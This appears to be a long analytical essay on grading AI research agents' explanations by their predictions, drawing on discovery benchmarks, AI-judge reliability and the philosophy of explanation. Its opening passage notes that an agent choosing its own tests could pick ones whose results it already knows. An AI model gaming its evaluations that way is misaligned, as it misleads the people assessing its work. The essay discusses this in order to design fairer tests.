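An agent that chooses its own tests can pick ones whose results it already knows, like the crash with an odd number of images. A hostile critic could choose tests so noisy or irrelevant that no explanation would do well. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to state where its explanation applies and commit to its predictions, and for someone else to pick the tests within that range by a rule announced in advance.

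An agent can predict well without being good at choosing experiments. In BoxingGym, Gandhi and colleagues also measured how informative the agents' experiments were, compared with the best of 100 random ones. GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments of the six models, but Qwen-2.5-32B chose less informative ones even though it predicted well in some of the simulated worlds.

The measure they used, expected information gain, can also serve as the rule for picking tests. It is the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty, on average over its possible results:

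expected information gain = H(before) − average H(after)

Here H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the rival explanations. It is 1 bit when two explanations are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) gives an equivalent definition, the mutual information between the result and the unknown quantity. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), which credits the idea to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956, derives this mutual information from the logarithmic score, so it has the same units as the score for a predicted failure.

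Suppose two explanations of why the regularisation trick works are equally likely. One is that it reduces overfitting. The other is that it speeds up training, and that the classifier had not finished training when the experiment ended. The table gives the probability, under each explanation, that the gain will fall below 0.6 points, half its original size. The number of training steps stays the same in every experiment except the third.

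| Experiment | If it reduces overfitting | If it speeds up training | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Twice the data | 30% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Three times as many training steps | 5% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Ten times the data | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Learning rate a thousand times too high | 99% | 99% | 0 |

If the gain fell with ten times the training data, the probability of the overfitting explanation would rise from 50 to 90 per cent; if it did not, the probability would drop to 10 per cent. Either result would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the experiment should provide 0.53 bits of information. Experiments for which the explanations predict the same result provide no information, however extreme the conditions. Training for longer is the best choice because it separates the explanations slightly better than ten times the data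 and needs no new images.

Van Dongen and colleagues use a similar measure, the average strength of evidence expected from a test in either direction, and show that it is higher for more specific hypotheses. Their example compares two treatments with 20 patients each. The expected strength is 6.32 for a hypothesis that predicts success rates of 20 to 30 per cent for one treatment and 70 to 80 per cent for the other. It is 3.14 for a hypothesis that predicts only that one rate is below half and the other above. An agent that predicts specific numbers therefore makes its explanation easier to test.

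Mayo's point about the swans applies here too, because the calculation assumes that one of the two explanations is true. A test that separates them well may do nothing to rule out a third. If the trick works by reducing the influence of mislabelled images, the gain might also shrink with more data, which would wrongly count in favour of the overfitting explanation. It helps to add more rivals, including a curve fitted to the earlier results, but nobody can list every alternative.

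### Costs, noise and silence

A budget that covers ten runs at the original size may cover only one at ten times the size. If the gain varies by 0.2 points between seeds, averaging ten small runs reduces the uncertainty to about 0.06, while a single large run leaves it at 0.2. This noise can cancel out the advantage of testing further from the original setting. If noise moved the probabilities for ten times the data from 90 and 10 per cent to 70 and 30, the expected information gain would drop from 0.53 bits to 0.12. Dividing the expected information gain by the cost of each experiment would help a grader choose between experiments, though BoxingGym does not account for cost.

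New settings also bring more auxiliary assumptions, so when a distant prediction fails, it is harder to tell whether the explanation was at fault.

Finally, a true explanation may imply nothing about a distant setting. In the document-search example, the sublinear transform certainly has no effect once the counts are binary. That holds for any collection of documents, but it doesn't indicate whether binary counts will improve the ranking of legal contracts. A forecaster who reads this explanation should leave the forecast for legal contracts unchanged, so the explanation scores zero bits.

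Zero is a fair score for that test, but adding up credit over many tests in distant settings would favour broad explanations over narrow ones that are equally true. Letting the agent state where its explanation applies would protect the narrow ones. But an agent could then claim only that its trick works "on this dataset, with this model", and no test in a distant setting could count against the explanation.

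## Accurate prediction without a correct explanation in discovery benchmarks

Scoring explanations by their predictions works only if good predictions tend to come from correct explanations. Three benchmarks published in 2026 make it possible to check this. In each, an agent investigates an unfamiliar system and receives separate scores for its predictions and its explanation.

### How the benchmarks grade an explanation

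DiscoverPhysics, by Wiemann and colleagues, consists of 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion. In one, the force alternates between attraction and repulsion, and in another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The agent places particles and gets noisy measurements of their paths. After up to 16 rounds of experiments, it submits its law as a Python program with a short written explanation. The program has to predict the paths of new particles, and Claude Opus 4.6 marks the explanation out of 10 against an expert-written rubric for that world. An agent passes a world if its prediction error is below 10 per cent of the natural variation in the paths and its explanation earns at least 9 points.

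One rubric covers a world where attraction decays exponentially with distance, an effect called screening. Full marks require the screened law, a roughly correct distance scale, and the right roles for the particles' two adjustable properties. An agent that finds an attractive force but describes it as a power law in distance gets 4 to 6 points.

In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) altered 20 classical laws and 24 relationships from recent papers. A run succeeds if the agent's predictions fall within a set tolerance on every hidden input. A stricter standard also requires the exact formula. GPT-6 Astra grades the explanation on whether it correctly describes the inputs' effects, draws a valid consequence from them, and stays within what the evidence supports.

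*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 26 problems from real research that scientists have only partly solved. The problems come from six fields, mostly neuroscience and astrophysics. Each starts from a puzzling observation, such as that two models of turbulence predict very different power from the same fusion reactor. The agent has four hours and a simulator. It submits a written description of a mechanism, a program that uses the mechanism to make predictions, and a log of its experiments.

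Geng and colleagues worked with experts to write 306 insight questions for grading the mechanism, each of the form "Does the discovered mechanism explain...?" Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, answer yes or no. They can run more experiments in the simulator, but they can't change or extend the mechanism. A judge can answer yes only if it gives a step-by-step account of how the mechanism's own parts produce the insight. Knowing the answer or seeing the effect in the simulator is not enough.

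### Similar accuracy, different explanations

EurekaBench found the largest gap between prediction and explanation.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions | Problems where the mechanism broke a basic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
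| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |

Geng and colleagues state in their abstract that agents surpass human scientists at prediction, but no agent does so on these averages. Neither the agents nor the human scientists made very accurate predictions. The best agents predicted as well as the human scientists with much less insight, which is a weaker result than almost perfect prediction with no insight.

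The comparison with humans also favors the scientists. The human entry is their own progress on each problem, and many of the insight questions come from that same work.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra predicted equally well, but Fable's mechanisms supported 13 percentage points more of the insights. In astrophysics, the five Claude and GPT agents had accuracies between 67.1 and 69.8 per cent, while their insight scores ranged from 33.6 to 63.4. When two agents differed on both scores for the same problem, the more accurate one had the lower insight score 39.9 per cent of the time. This would happen about half the time if accuracy and insight were unrelated, so accuracy is a weak guide to insight here.

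In DiscoverPhysics, the gap is much smaller. GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, 0.002 against 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 had the highest average explanation score, 0.61 against 0.59 for GPT-5.5, but each explanation score has a standard error of 0.03, so the two models are effectively tied on explanation. The three models with the lowest errors also had the three best explanation scores. However, gpt-oss-20b had the fourth-lowest error of the 11 models and the second-worst explanation score.

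GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving significantly after four rounds of experiments, though its prediction error kept falling. Opus 4.7 started out worse but improved on both measures through 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants, which improves the fit but not the understanding.

SciGame seems to show the most extreme gap between predicting accurately and finding the correct law, but Astra's explanations were better than that gap suggests. When GPT-6 Astra investigated altered classical laws with experiments of its own choosing, its predictions were within tolerance in 95.0 per cent of runs, but it found the exact formula in only 1.7 per cent. According to Zhao and colleagues, strong models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a physically motivated law. Astra's explanations of the altered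 laws still scored 0.89 out of 1. A polynomial can correctly show which inputs matter and the direction of their effects, so Astra could describe the system's behaviour well without finding the law. Requiring the exact formula is also a harsh standard. On the unaltered classical laws, Astra's predictions were always within tolerance, but it found the exact formula in only 63.3 per cent of runs.

The opposite failure also occurred on altered versions of the recent relationships, where GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations scored 0.82 but its predictions were within tolerance in only 5.6 per cent of runs. The judge marks the text without seeing the numerical errors, and its instructions allow credit for a partly correct or suitably cautious account. Replacing the prediction score with a judge's mark would therefore mean accepting some explanations that don't yield accurate predictions.

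### Why the agents missed the insights

Experts who read the experiment logs of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found that the agents often mistook a good fit for an explanation. In a problem about how the worm *C. elegans* zigzags while foraging, an agent adjusted the strength of the connections between neurons until the circuit produced the target response, then presented the adjusted circuit as the mechanism. In another worm problem, the agent chose which neurons to measure without checking that those neurons control the behaviour.

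Some failures came from not running an obvious next experiment. While working on the fusion reactor, Fable identified one effect as a possible artefact of the simulation, but didn't change the setting that would have shown whether it was. Astra measured how the plasma responded to gradients in temperature and density, but never tested whether a different kind of turbulence would improve the reactor's performance.

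A hydrology problem shows how an agent can improve its accuracy without learning more about the system it is studying. The agents had to work out 15 properties of a river catchment from a record of its streamflow, and their score depended on the error in each property. Some properties, such as how readily meltwater refreezes, leave almost no trace in the record. Both agents realised that the safest answer for such a property is near the middle of its permitted range. In Astra's own tests, moving uncertain answers towards the middle cut the average error by 29 per cent, from 0.189 to 0.134. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, and Astra described it honestly, writing that "it is not evidence that a particular catchment has the midpoint property".

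Astra often acknowledged such limits. It described another result as an empirical model of responses and added that it had not identified a biological circuit. Its low insight score therefore reflects many missing explanations as well as wrong ones. A missing explanation is less likely to mislead than a wrong one, but both score zero on an insight question.

Agents may also miss insights because they are not looking for them. Geng and colleagues tested this with Fable on one neuroscience problem and one fusion problem. Fable had already been told that a reviewer would judge its insights. Also telling it that a good mechanism should open up new research raised the insight part of its combined score by 10.0 points on the first problem and 7.9 on the second. Giving it the actual insight questions raised that part by 32.5 and 15.8 points.

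Two problems are too few to tell how large such increases usually are, but these suggest that Fable could have found many of the insights if it had known where to look. The questions may also have given away some answers, because asking whether a mechanism explains an effect suggests that the effect probably exists. As Geng and colleagues point out, a scientist facing a new phenomenon has no such list of questions.

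### Rival causal models that must predict first

An agent's prose and its prediction program can drift apart if nothing forces them to agree. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, a separate project from SciGame, built a system that derives its predictions directly from its explanations. It writes each hypothesis as a structural causal model, which consists of a diagram of which quantities affect which, with an equation for each affected quantity. In DiscoverPhysics it keeps up to six rival hypotheses and repeats the following loop:

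1. For each hypothesis, the system infers what values any hidden quantities must have to account for the results so far.
2. It chooses an experiment on which the hypotheses disagree strongly.
3. It records each hypothesis's prediction before the experiment runs.
4. It compares the predictions with the result and describes any pattern that a hypothesis missed, such as a force that fades faster than expected at long range.
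5. It revises the hypothesis to fit that pattern with the smallest change that will do. It tries new constants or equations before it redraws the diagram or adds a hidden cause.
6. It checks the revised hypothesis against all the earlier results and discards it if it contradicts them.

With this loop, prediction and explanation improved together.

| Model | Explanation score, standard agent | Explanation score, EvoSCM | Prediction error, standard agent | Prediction error, EvoSCM |
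|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 65.3% | 0.525 | 0.0023 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.6% | 75.1% | 0.028 | 0.00028 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6% | 79.1% | 0.00078 | 0.00010 |

GPT-5.4's prediction error fell by a factor of more than 200, and its chance of passing a world on the first attempt rose from 2 to 38 per cent. In tests with GPT-5.5, Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time.

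| Version | Explanation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75.1% | 0.00028 |
| Rewrites hypotheses freely instead of making small edits | 70.7% | 0.00055 |
| Doesn't infer hidden quantities | 69.6% | 0.00057 |
| Doesn't check revisions against earlier results | 67.1% | 0.00088 |
| Doesn't describe the missed patterns | 66.4% | 0.00099 |
| Doesn't predict before the experiment | 63.5% | 0.0048 |
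| Writes hypotheses as ordinary prose | 48.2% | 0.078 |
| Chooses experiments at random | 47.5% | 0.105 |

The eight versions rank in the same order on both measures. Within this system, lower prediction error reliably indicated a better explanation, probably because the predictions and explanations came from the same equations.

Without the requirement to predict first, EvoSCM's prediction error was 17 times higher. Dropping predictions did no measurable harm in Smith's motif-finding system, but there the agent predicted only a total score. EvoSCM's predictions come from rival explanations, so the system can use a miss to identify which explanation to change. Choosing good experiments mattered even more. With random experiments, EvoSCM explained the worlds slightly worse than the standard agent did.

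These results are imperfect evidence about causal models. EvoSCM had extra procedures designed for physics. In the two-particle worlds, for example, it had to test the force over at least an eightfold range of distances and vary the starting time where possible. Those checks cover several features that the rubrics reward. EvoSCM could also run paired experiments with the same random noise to cancel it out. Every five-attempt pass rate that Zhao and colleagues report is a whole number of elevenths, which suggests that they used only the 11 public worlds. That may be why their standard GPT-5.4 agent scored 39.8 per cent for explanation, compared with 29 per cent in DiscoverPhysics's own results.

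Methods that improved prediction didn't always improve explanation. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with four other published methods for improving an agent. Of these, ModelSMC had the lowest prediction error (0.018) but also the worst explanation score (43.3 per cent). Its predictions were more accurate than the standard agent's, but its explanations scored lower.

The team's transfer test is harder to interpret. As in BoxingGym, findings from one model helped another. Qwen3.6 scored 30.7 per cent for explaining the worlds unaided and 74.0 per cent when given the causal models that GPT-5.6 Sol had developed. But the causal models contained finished equations for those worlds, so much of Qwen's improvement may come from being given the answer.

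### How far to trust the judges

All of these explanation scores depend on AI judges. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may accept a confident conclusion without checking that it follows from the mechanism, and their experts thought some of the scores were too generous. The fusion expert thought Fable's work on the reactor was better than the other submissions they had reviewed, but closer to the work of a master's student than that of a researcher.

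The scores also depend on the judges' instructions. When the judges had no simulator and counted only insights the agent itself had found, Fable's score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 per cent. Most of the rules were also stricter. The agent had to state the insight and run an experiment specifically to test it, and one explanation could not earn credit for several questions. So nearly half of Fable's original score may come from consequences the judges worked out for it.

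A judge might also be biased towards its own company's models. DiscoverPhysics used a Claude model as its only judge. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but find it reassuring that the judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations above Opus 4.7's when the agents had two, four or eight rounds. In SciGame, GPT-6 Astra marked its own explanations and gave them some of the highest scores. Those scores may be deserved, because its predictions, which no judge marks, were also among the most accurate.

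Judges can also be too harsh. In the world with screening, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a force proportional to 1/r^1.5, where r is the distance. The judge described this answer as a static, attractive power law that missed the screening. Such an answer earns 4 to 6 points under the rubric, but the judge gave it 3.

A second case matters more because it looks like a clear example of accurate prediction with a wrong explanation. The force in this two-dimensional world comes from a fractional Laplacian, the operator behind ordinary gravity raised to a power α. Qwen3.5 reported an inverse-square law. Its predictions were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.0005, but the judge gave the explanation only 5 out of 10. The judge's reason was that the ordinary operator produces an inverse-square law in two dimensions.

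That reason is wrong. In two dimensions the ordinary operator produces a force proportional to 1/r, as the same judge correctly noted when it marked the benchmark's gravity world. A fractional operator with α = ½ produces

force = 1/(2πr²) ≈ 0.16/r²

and Qwen3.5 reported a constant of about 0.16. If this world uses α = ½, Qwen3.5's law was exactly right, and it lost half the marks for not naming the operator. If α has some other value, the law was wrong, but the test particles didn't reveal it. Neither possibility supports the idea that a wrong law can survive a demanding prediction test.

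### Whether the prediction tests were too narrow

The same doubt applies to the benchmarks as a whole. One insight in EurekaBench's fusion example concerns how turbulence would affect power in a larger reactor or a stronger magnetic field. An examiner could simulate the larger reactor and score a forecast of its power. On this view, an agent that misses the insight has failed a prediction that the accuracy score didn't include, and the gap between the two scores partly reflects how little the accuracy tests covered. Similarly, the transformer that predicted planets' positions almost perfectly failed only when researchers asked it for forces.

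The limited range of the hidden test inputs probably helped SciGame's polynomials too. A polynomial can match the true law closely within that range but be very inaccurate outside it, like the rules fitted to the regularisation trick's gains.

Broader tests catch wrong explanations. In the DiscoverPhysics world where the force reverses over time, Wiemann and colleagues compared two runs of Opus 4.7 that differed only in their random seed. In one, the agent measured the particles over long periods, noticed the oscillation and found the law. In the other, it guessed a constant 1/r attraction from the first results, then measured over shorter and shorter periods, which were too short to reveal the reversal. It became confident in a law that fit its own experiments but failed on the held-out particles.

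The rubrics can also be too narrow, because they reward only what the experts thought to ask about. Geng and colleagues note that an agent whose mechanism explains some other phenomenon gets no credit for it. For example, in the world with screening, EvoSCM's remaining hypotheses agreed at long range but differed by a factor of 2.4 at a distance of 0.01. It ran an experiment there and found that the force stops growing at very short distances. The rubric for that world doesn't include this feature, which turned out to be a numerical safeguard in the simulator's code. The feature is still part of the simulated world, though, and a prediction test at short range would have rewarded finding it.

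More prediction tests would not cover everything the insight questions test. A program could forecast every possible experiment correctly and still fail a question that requires a step-by-step account, if nobody could follow how the program worked. But many of the questions are about what happens under new conditions. Examiners could turn those into forecasts and check them against the simulator instead of relying on a judge's opinion. They would have to keep the questions secret, since Fable's insight scores rose sharply once it had seen them.

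## Whether predictions can tell an explanation from a fitted curve

A test can include only finitely many predictions, and many incompatible explanations will fit any finite set of results. Philosophers call this underdetermination. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it doesn't show whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

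For curves through data points, the number of candidates is infinite. The invented regularisation trick added 1.2 points with the original data and 0.9 with twice as much. Let x be the amount of data, with 1 as the original amount, and let f(x) be any rule that fits both results. Then

f(x) + c(x − 1)(x − 2)

also fits both, whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at both measurements. At ten times the data the term equals 72c, so some value of c gives any prediction one likes. Measuring the gain there would settle c, but a term with a further factor of (x − 10) would create a new infinite set of rules.

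Nobody would seriously propose most of these rules. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, calls the general thesis "little more than speculation" and says it rests on too thin an account of how evidence supports theories. Scientists rarely choose a fundamental theory by drawing curves through points, but research agents often do something similar. In SciGame, strong models tended to fit polynomials, and some agents in WhatWorkedBench submitted ready-made regressions.

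Some rival theories make the same predictions in every possible experiment. Newton's laws, for example, predict the same results whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. A grader can safely give such rivals the same score, since no practical use will depend on the difference. The practical worry is a rule that agrees with the true explanation on every experiment in the test but disagrees on the next one.

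The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin add that two theories with the same consequences can still differ in how well the evidence supports them, for example because one follows from a broader theory that has succeeded elsewhere. Decades of experiments with other methods support the overfitting explanation, while a polynomial fitted to two gains is supported only by those gains. A score based only on one method's ablations leaves out that wider support.

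### One logical form for both

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, saw no logical difference between explaining an event and predicting it. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises, because the glass warms and expands first, which makes more room inside, and the mercury then expands by more than the glass did. To explain this, on their account, is to deduce it from two kinds of statement:

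- conditions C₁, …, Cₖ, such as that the tube is glass, contains mercury and is now in hot water
- laws L₁, …, Lᵣ, such as those for how glass and mercury expand

The deduction must depend on the laws, and every statement in it must be true. The same deduction explains the event if it has already happened and predicts it if it has not. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have predicted the event.

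If they were right, scoring explanations by their predictions would need little further defence. But a deduction can meet all their conditions without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the standard counterexample of a flagpole. A pole of height h casts a shadow of length s when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon:

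s = h / tan θ

A pole's height h explains the length s of its shadow when the sun is at elevation θ. The law relating them, h = s tan θ, also predicts the height exactly from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. A falling barometer likewise predicts rain without explaining it. Wesley Salmon gave a third example. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so John Jones, who regularly takes them, won't become pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason.

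A research agent can make the same mistakes. It might notice that the regularisation trick helps most in runs with long log files. Longer training produces both longer logs and more overfitting, so forecasts based on log length will be good even though log length, like a barometer reading, doesn't cause what it predicts. Or the agent might always have used the trick together with a slower start to training, and credit both for the gain. Its forecasts for the pair will be right even if the slow start, like John Jones's pills, contributes nothing.

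### What would happen under an intervention

The usual diagnosis of these cases is that an explanation has to cite causes. The philosopher James Woodward gives this a form that an experimenter can use. On his account, an explanation shows what would happen under interventions, which are changes that someone makes to one quantity from outside while leaving its other causes alone. Shortening the flagpole shortens the shadow, but lengthening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't raise the pole. Pushing the barometer's needle down doesn't bring rain. In the notation of causal models,

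P(rain | needle falls) is high, but P(rain | do(needle falls)) is just the usual chance of rain

where "do" marks a change imposed from outside.

An ablation is a better test than another forecast from the agent's own logs because it is an intervention. Switching off the slow start would show that it contributes nothing. Padding the log files with blank lines would leave the gain unchanged, but an agent that thought the logs caused the gain would not predict that.

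An explanation doesn't have to make the outcome likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* describes a radioactive source placed in a chamber for a fixed time. If the source decays, a Geiger counter releases a poisonous gas that kills a cat. Putting the source there explains the death even if the chance of decay was only 10 per cent. A grader who accepts only yes-or-no forecasts would give this explanation no credit, because the best guess is still that the cat survives. If the grader accepted probabilities and used a proper scoring rule, the explanation would earn credit for raising the forecast chance of death from almost zero to 10 per cent.

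### Explanations as a source of new predictions

By the late 1960s most philosophers had given up the idea that explanation and prediction have the same form. Douglas argues in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009) that they then went too far and left prediction out of their theories of explanation almost entirely. In her view, people need explanations because their minds are limited. An explanation organises a complicated subject well enough for someone to work out a new prediction, which then tests the explanation.

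This requirement is weaker than Hempel and Oppenheim's, because the explanation need not have been able to predict the event it explains, as long as it leads to other predictions. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails because it implies nothing about any other animal. Douglas also cites J. D. Trout's argument that a feeling of understanding can come from overconfidence and hindsight. That is a good reason to grade explanations by their predictions instead of by whether readers feel they understand.

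Douglas's view is probably the best philosophical support for the scoring scheme, but the scheme captures only part of it. She values explanations partly because they suggest tests that nobody would otherwise have thought of. When a grader chooses the experiments, the score measures how well an explanation helps a forecaster predict their results, but not whether it suggests new experiments.

She also discusses whether a being that could predict everything would still want explanations. Salmon argued in 1978 that it would, because it would still lack knowledge of the mechanisms behind events, but he later wrote that such a being "would have no occasion to ask 'Why?'" The same could be true of the agent that predicts gains from several hundred papers on regularisation and has no view about why they occur. If it correctly predicted the result of every possible experiment, it is hard to name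 anything useful it would lack. Real agents have read about only some experiments, so they need to know which rule still works for the others.

### Copernicus and Ptolemy

A better explanation can make worse predictions at first. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this objection in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, where RLVR means training AI on rewards that a program can check. Copernicus put the sun at the centre in 1543, but his planets moved in circles, and his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's earth-centred system, which astronomers had been correcting for centuries. His system was also no simpler, because he rejected one of Ptolemy's most useful devices, an off-centre point from which a planet's motion looks uniform, and had to add more small circles to make up for it.

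A score based on planetary positions would have favoured Ptolemy, but Copernicus did well on other tests. His theory implied the phases of Venus that Galileo saw in 1610, and it accounted for the planets' apparent backward motion without an extra assumption. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles the earth and the planets circle the sun, did both too. One test that could distinguish Copernicus's system from Tycho's was the slight yearly shift in a star's position caused by the earth's motion, which nobody managed to measure until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838.

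Copernicus's theory combined a true claim (the planets go round the sun) with a false one (they move in circles). Predictions of Mars's position depend on both claims, so the false one lowered the true one's score. Predictions of Venus's phases depend mainly on the true claim. A grader can reduce this problem by choosing tests that each depend mainly on one claim.

The long wait is less of a problem in machine learning because experimenters, unlike astronomers, can change almost anything they study and see the result within hours or days. But a new mechanism can still predict less accurately at first than a mature statistical fit. For example, the explanation "reduces overfitting" may give a rough forecast of 0.5 points where a regression tuned on hundreds of runs gives 0.42, and on ordinary tests the regression will look like the better explanation.

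### Why simpler rules predict better

Many accounts can fit the same results, so choosing among them requires another criterion, usually simplicity. In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's estimate to explain why simpler theories tend to predict better. The estimate subtracts one from a rule's log probability for each adjustable parameter, because every extra parameter gives the rule another way to fit noise.

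Consider three accounts of the document-search program, for the version of the task with six switches.

| Account | Numbers it contains | On a new collection of documents |
|---|---|---|
| A table of every result | 64 | Someone has to measure all 64 again |
| A regression with a term for each switch and each pair | 22 | Someone has to measure at least 22 scores and refit it |
| "Once the counts are binary, the sublinear transform does nothing" | 0 | It still holds |

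The regression's 22 parameters are one constant, six terms for single switches and 15 for pairs. Suppose the scores vary normally between random seeds, with a known standard deviation of 0.2 points. The table fits all 64 results perfectly, but it has 42 more parameters than the regression, so its log probability has to be at least 42 higher to make up for them. That happens only if the regression's root-mean-square error is more than about 0.23 points. If the error is smaller, the regression should better predict a second run of the same 64 experiments, because the table's extra parameters mostly record noise.

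The sentence about binary counts predicts no score by itself, but it implies that some combinations have equal scores. This makes 16 of the 64 measurements unnecessary on each collection, including new ones, while the table and the regression need new measurements every time. Simplicity can't replace accuracy when scoring explanations, since an empty sentence is shorter still. The sentence's advantage is how much it predicts for its length.

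A penalty for extra parameters can be avoided by fixing their values after seeing the data. In the earlier example, the wavy curve lost to the straight line only because it had more parameters. If someone sets all the parameters to their best-fitting values and presents each curve as a theory with nothing left to adjust, the scores become −20 for the line and −17 for the wavy curve, and the wavy curve wins. Forster and Sober raised a problem of this kind themselves. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* answers that trading fit against simplicity works only among models that someone had a reason to consider before seeing the data. So even with a simplicity bonus, explanations still need to be fixed in advance, the safeguard that Hitchcock and Sober linked to overfitting.

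A limit on length, like the token limit in BoxingGym, has a similar weakness. It stops an agent from pasting in its logs, and a thirty-word explanation has no room for 64 separate scores. But a short text can carry a lot of information if the reader knows how to decode it. The single number 0.384544629544, read three digits at a time, contains all four scores from the document-search example, and a longer number could hold all 64. A well-read forecaster can also derive numerical predictions for dozens of experiments from the six words "the usual effect of stronger regularisation". A limit tight enough to prevent all this would also exclude true explanations that need several conditions.

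Simple rules can also be wrong. In *Model Selection*, Norton argues that no universal principle favours simplicity, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the subject. The results from WhatWorkedBench fit this view well. A regression on pairs of switches predicts well where most interactions involve no more than two components, but it recovered almost nothing on the heartbeat and network-link tasks, several of which had larger interactions.

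### What a robust agent must have learned

Testing predictions under interventions rules out some candidate explanations without relying on a preference for short rules. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The environment in their theorem is a set of variables that affect one another. A causal model of it consists of a diagram of which variables directly affect which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and its payoff, or utility, depends on both the decision and the environment. Its regret δ is how far it falls short of the best possible decision rule:

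δ = expected utility of the best rule − expected utility of the agent's rule

A local intervention changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by setting it to a constant or adding a fixed amount. Suppose the agent's regret stays below δ under every local intervention and every random mixture of local interventions. Then someone who sees only the agent's decisions can work out a causal model whose probabilities are close to the true ones. For small δ, the largest possible error grows in proportion to δ. If the regret is zero, the observer can work out the exact causal diagram and probabilities for everything that affects the utility.

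The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. For example, suppose an agent has to guess whether a training run will diverge (fail because its errors grow out of control), and scores a point for each correct guess. An experimenter sabotages a known share of the runs so that they always diverge. The agent guesses "no" at first and switches to "yes" when the share passes 37.5 per cent. If r is the rate at which untouched runs diverge, the two guesses must be equally good at that point:

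0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, so r = 0.2

The experimenter then doubles the learning rate and repeats the procedure. The agent now switches at one sixth, which gives r = 0.4. The agent has never stated either rate, but its guesses show that it expects doubling the learning rate to raise the divergence rate from 20 to 40 per cent. If it guesses optimally, that expectation is correct.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret under such changes. In this setting, then, an agent can adapt well if and only if it has an approximately correct causal model.

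The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent has to do well under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe, though it may know which intervention has taken place. With a smaller set of interventions, Richens and Everitt expect that only part of the model could be recovered. When the agent's regret is larger, the recovered model misses weak causes. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about it. The theorem doesn't hold for a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so may never affect which decision is best.

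The proof also assumes that the decision doesn't alter the environment, which is true of forecasting but not of steering a robot. Richens and Everitt expected that this assumption could be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper covering decisions that do alter the environment.

This helps explain why the transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly but forces badly. It was trained and tested on the same kind of solar system, so it didn't need to learn what would happen if someone changed the law of gravity or added a second sun. A curve fitter can do well over a narrow range of conditions, but to do well under every intervention, its curve would have to contain the causal model. There would then be no difference between fitting the curve and knowing the causes. Real tests of explanations cover only a handful of interventions.

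### Why the theorem does not cover the written explanation

The theorem concerns what an agent's decisions reveal, which may differ from what the agent writes. The agent that guessed which runs would diverge could have named an irrelevant cause, and its guesses would still have revealed the right rates. Another agent could copy a correct explanation from a paper and then guess badly under most interventions. So adapting well is evidence that an agent has a causal model, but not that its explanation describes that model.

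Forecasting is one of the decisions the theorem covers, so if a forecaster reads an explanation and then predicts well under every intervention, the forecaster and the text together must contain the causal model. The forecaster may have supplied all of it. But if the explanation is a program that computes these predictions by itself, as in EvoSCM, the program must contain the model.

Even then, the program may be unreadable. A complete and accurate table of 64 results gives the right answer for every setting of the six switches, so by this standard it captures their effects on the score perfectly. But it contains nothing about the steps between the switches and the score, or about a seventh switch. Richens and Everitt mention AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold but, according to one study they cite, has not improved understanding of the folding process. They suggest extracting causal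 models from the behaviour of robust agents. That would be an alternative to asking agents for explanations, but it requires many queries, and their demonstration used simulated environments with two hidden variables.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

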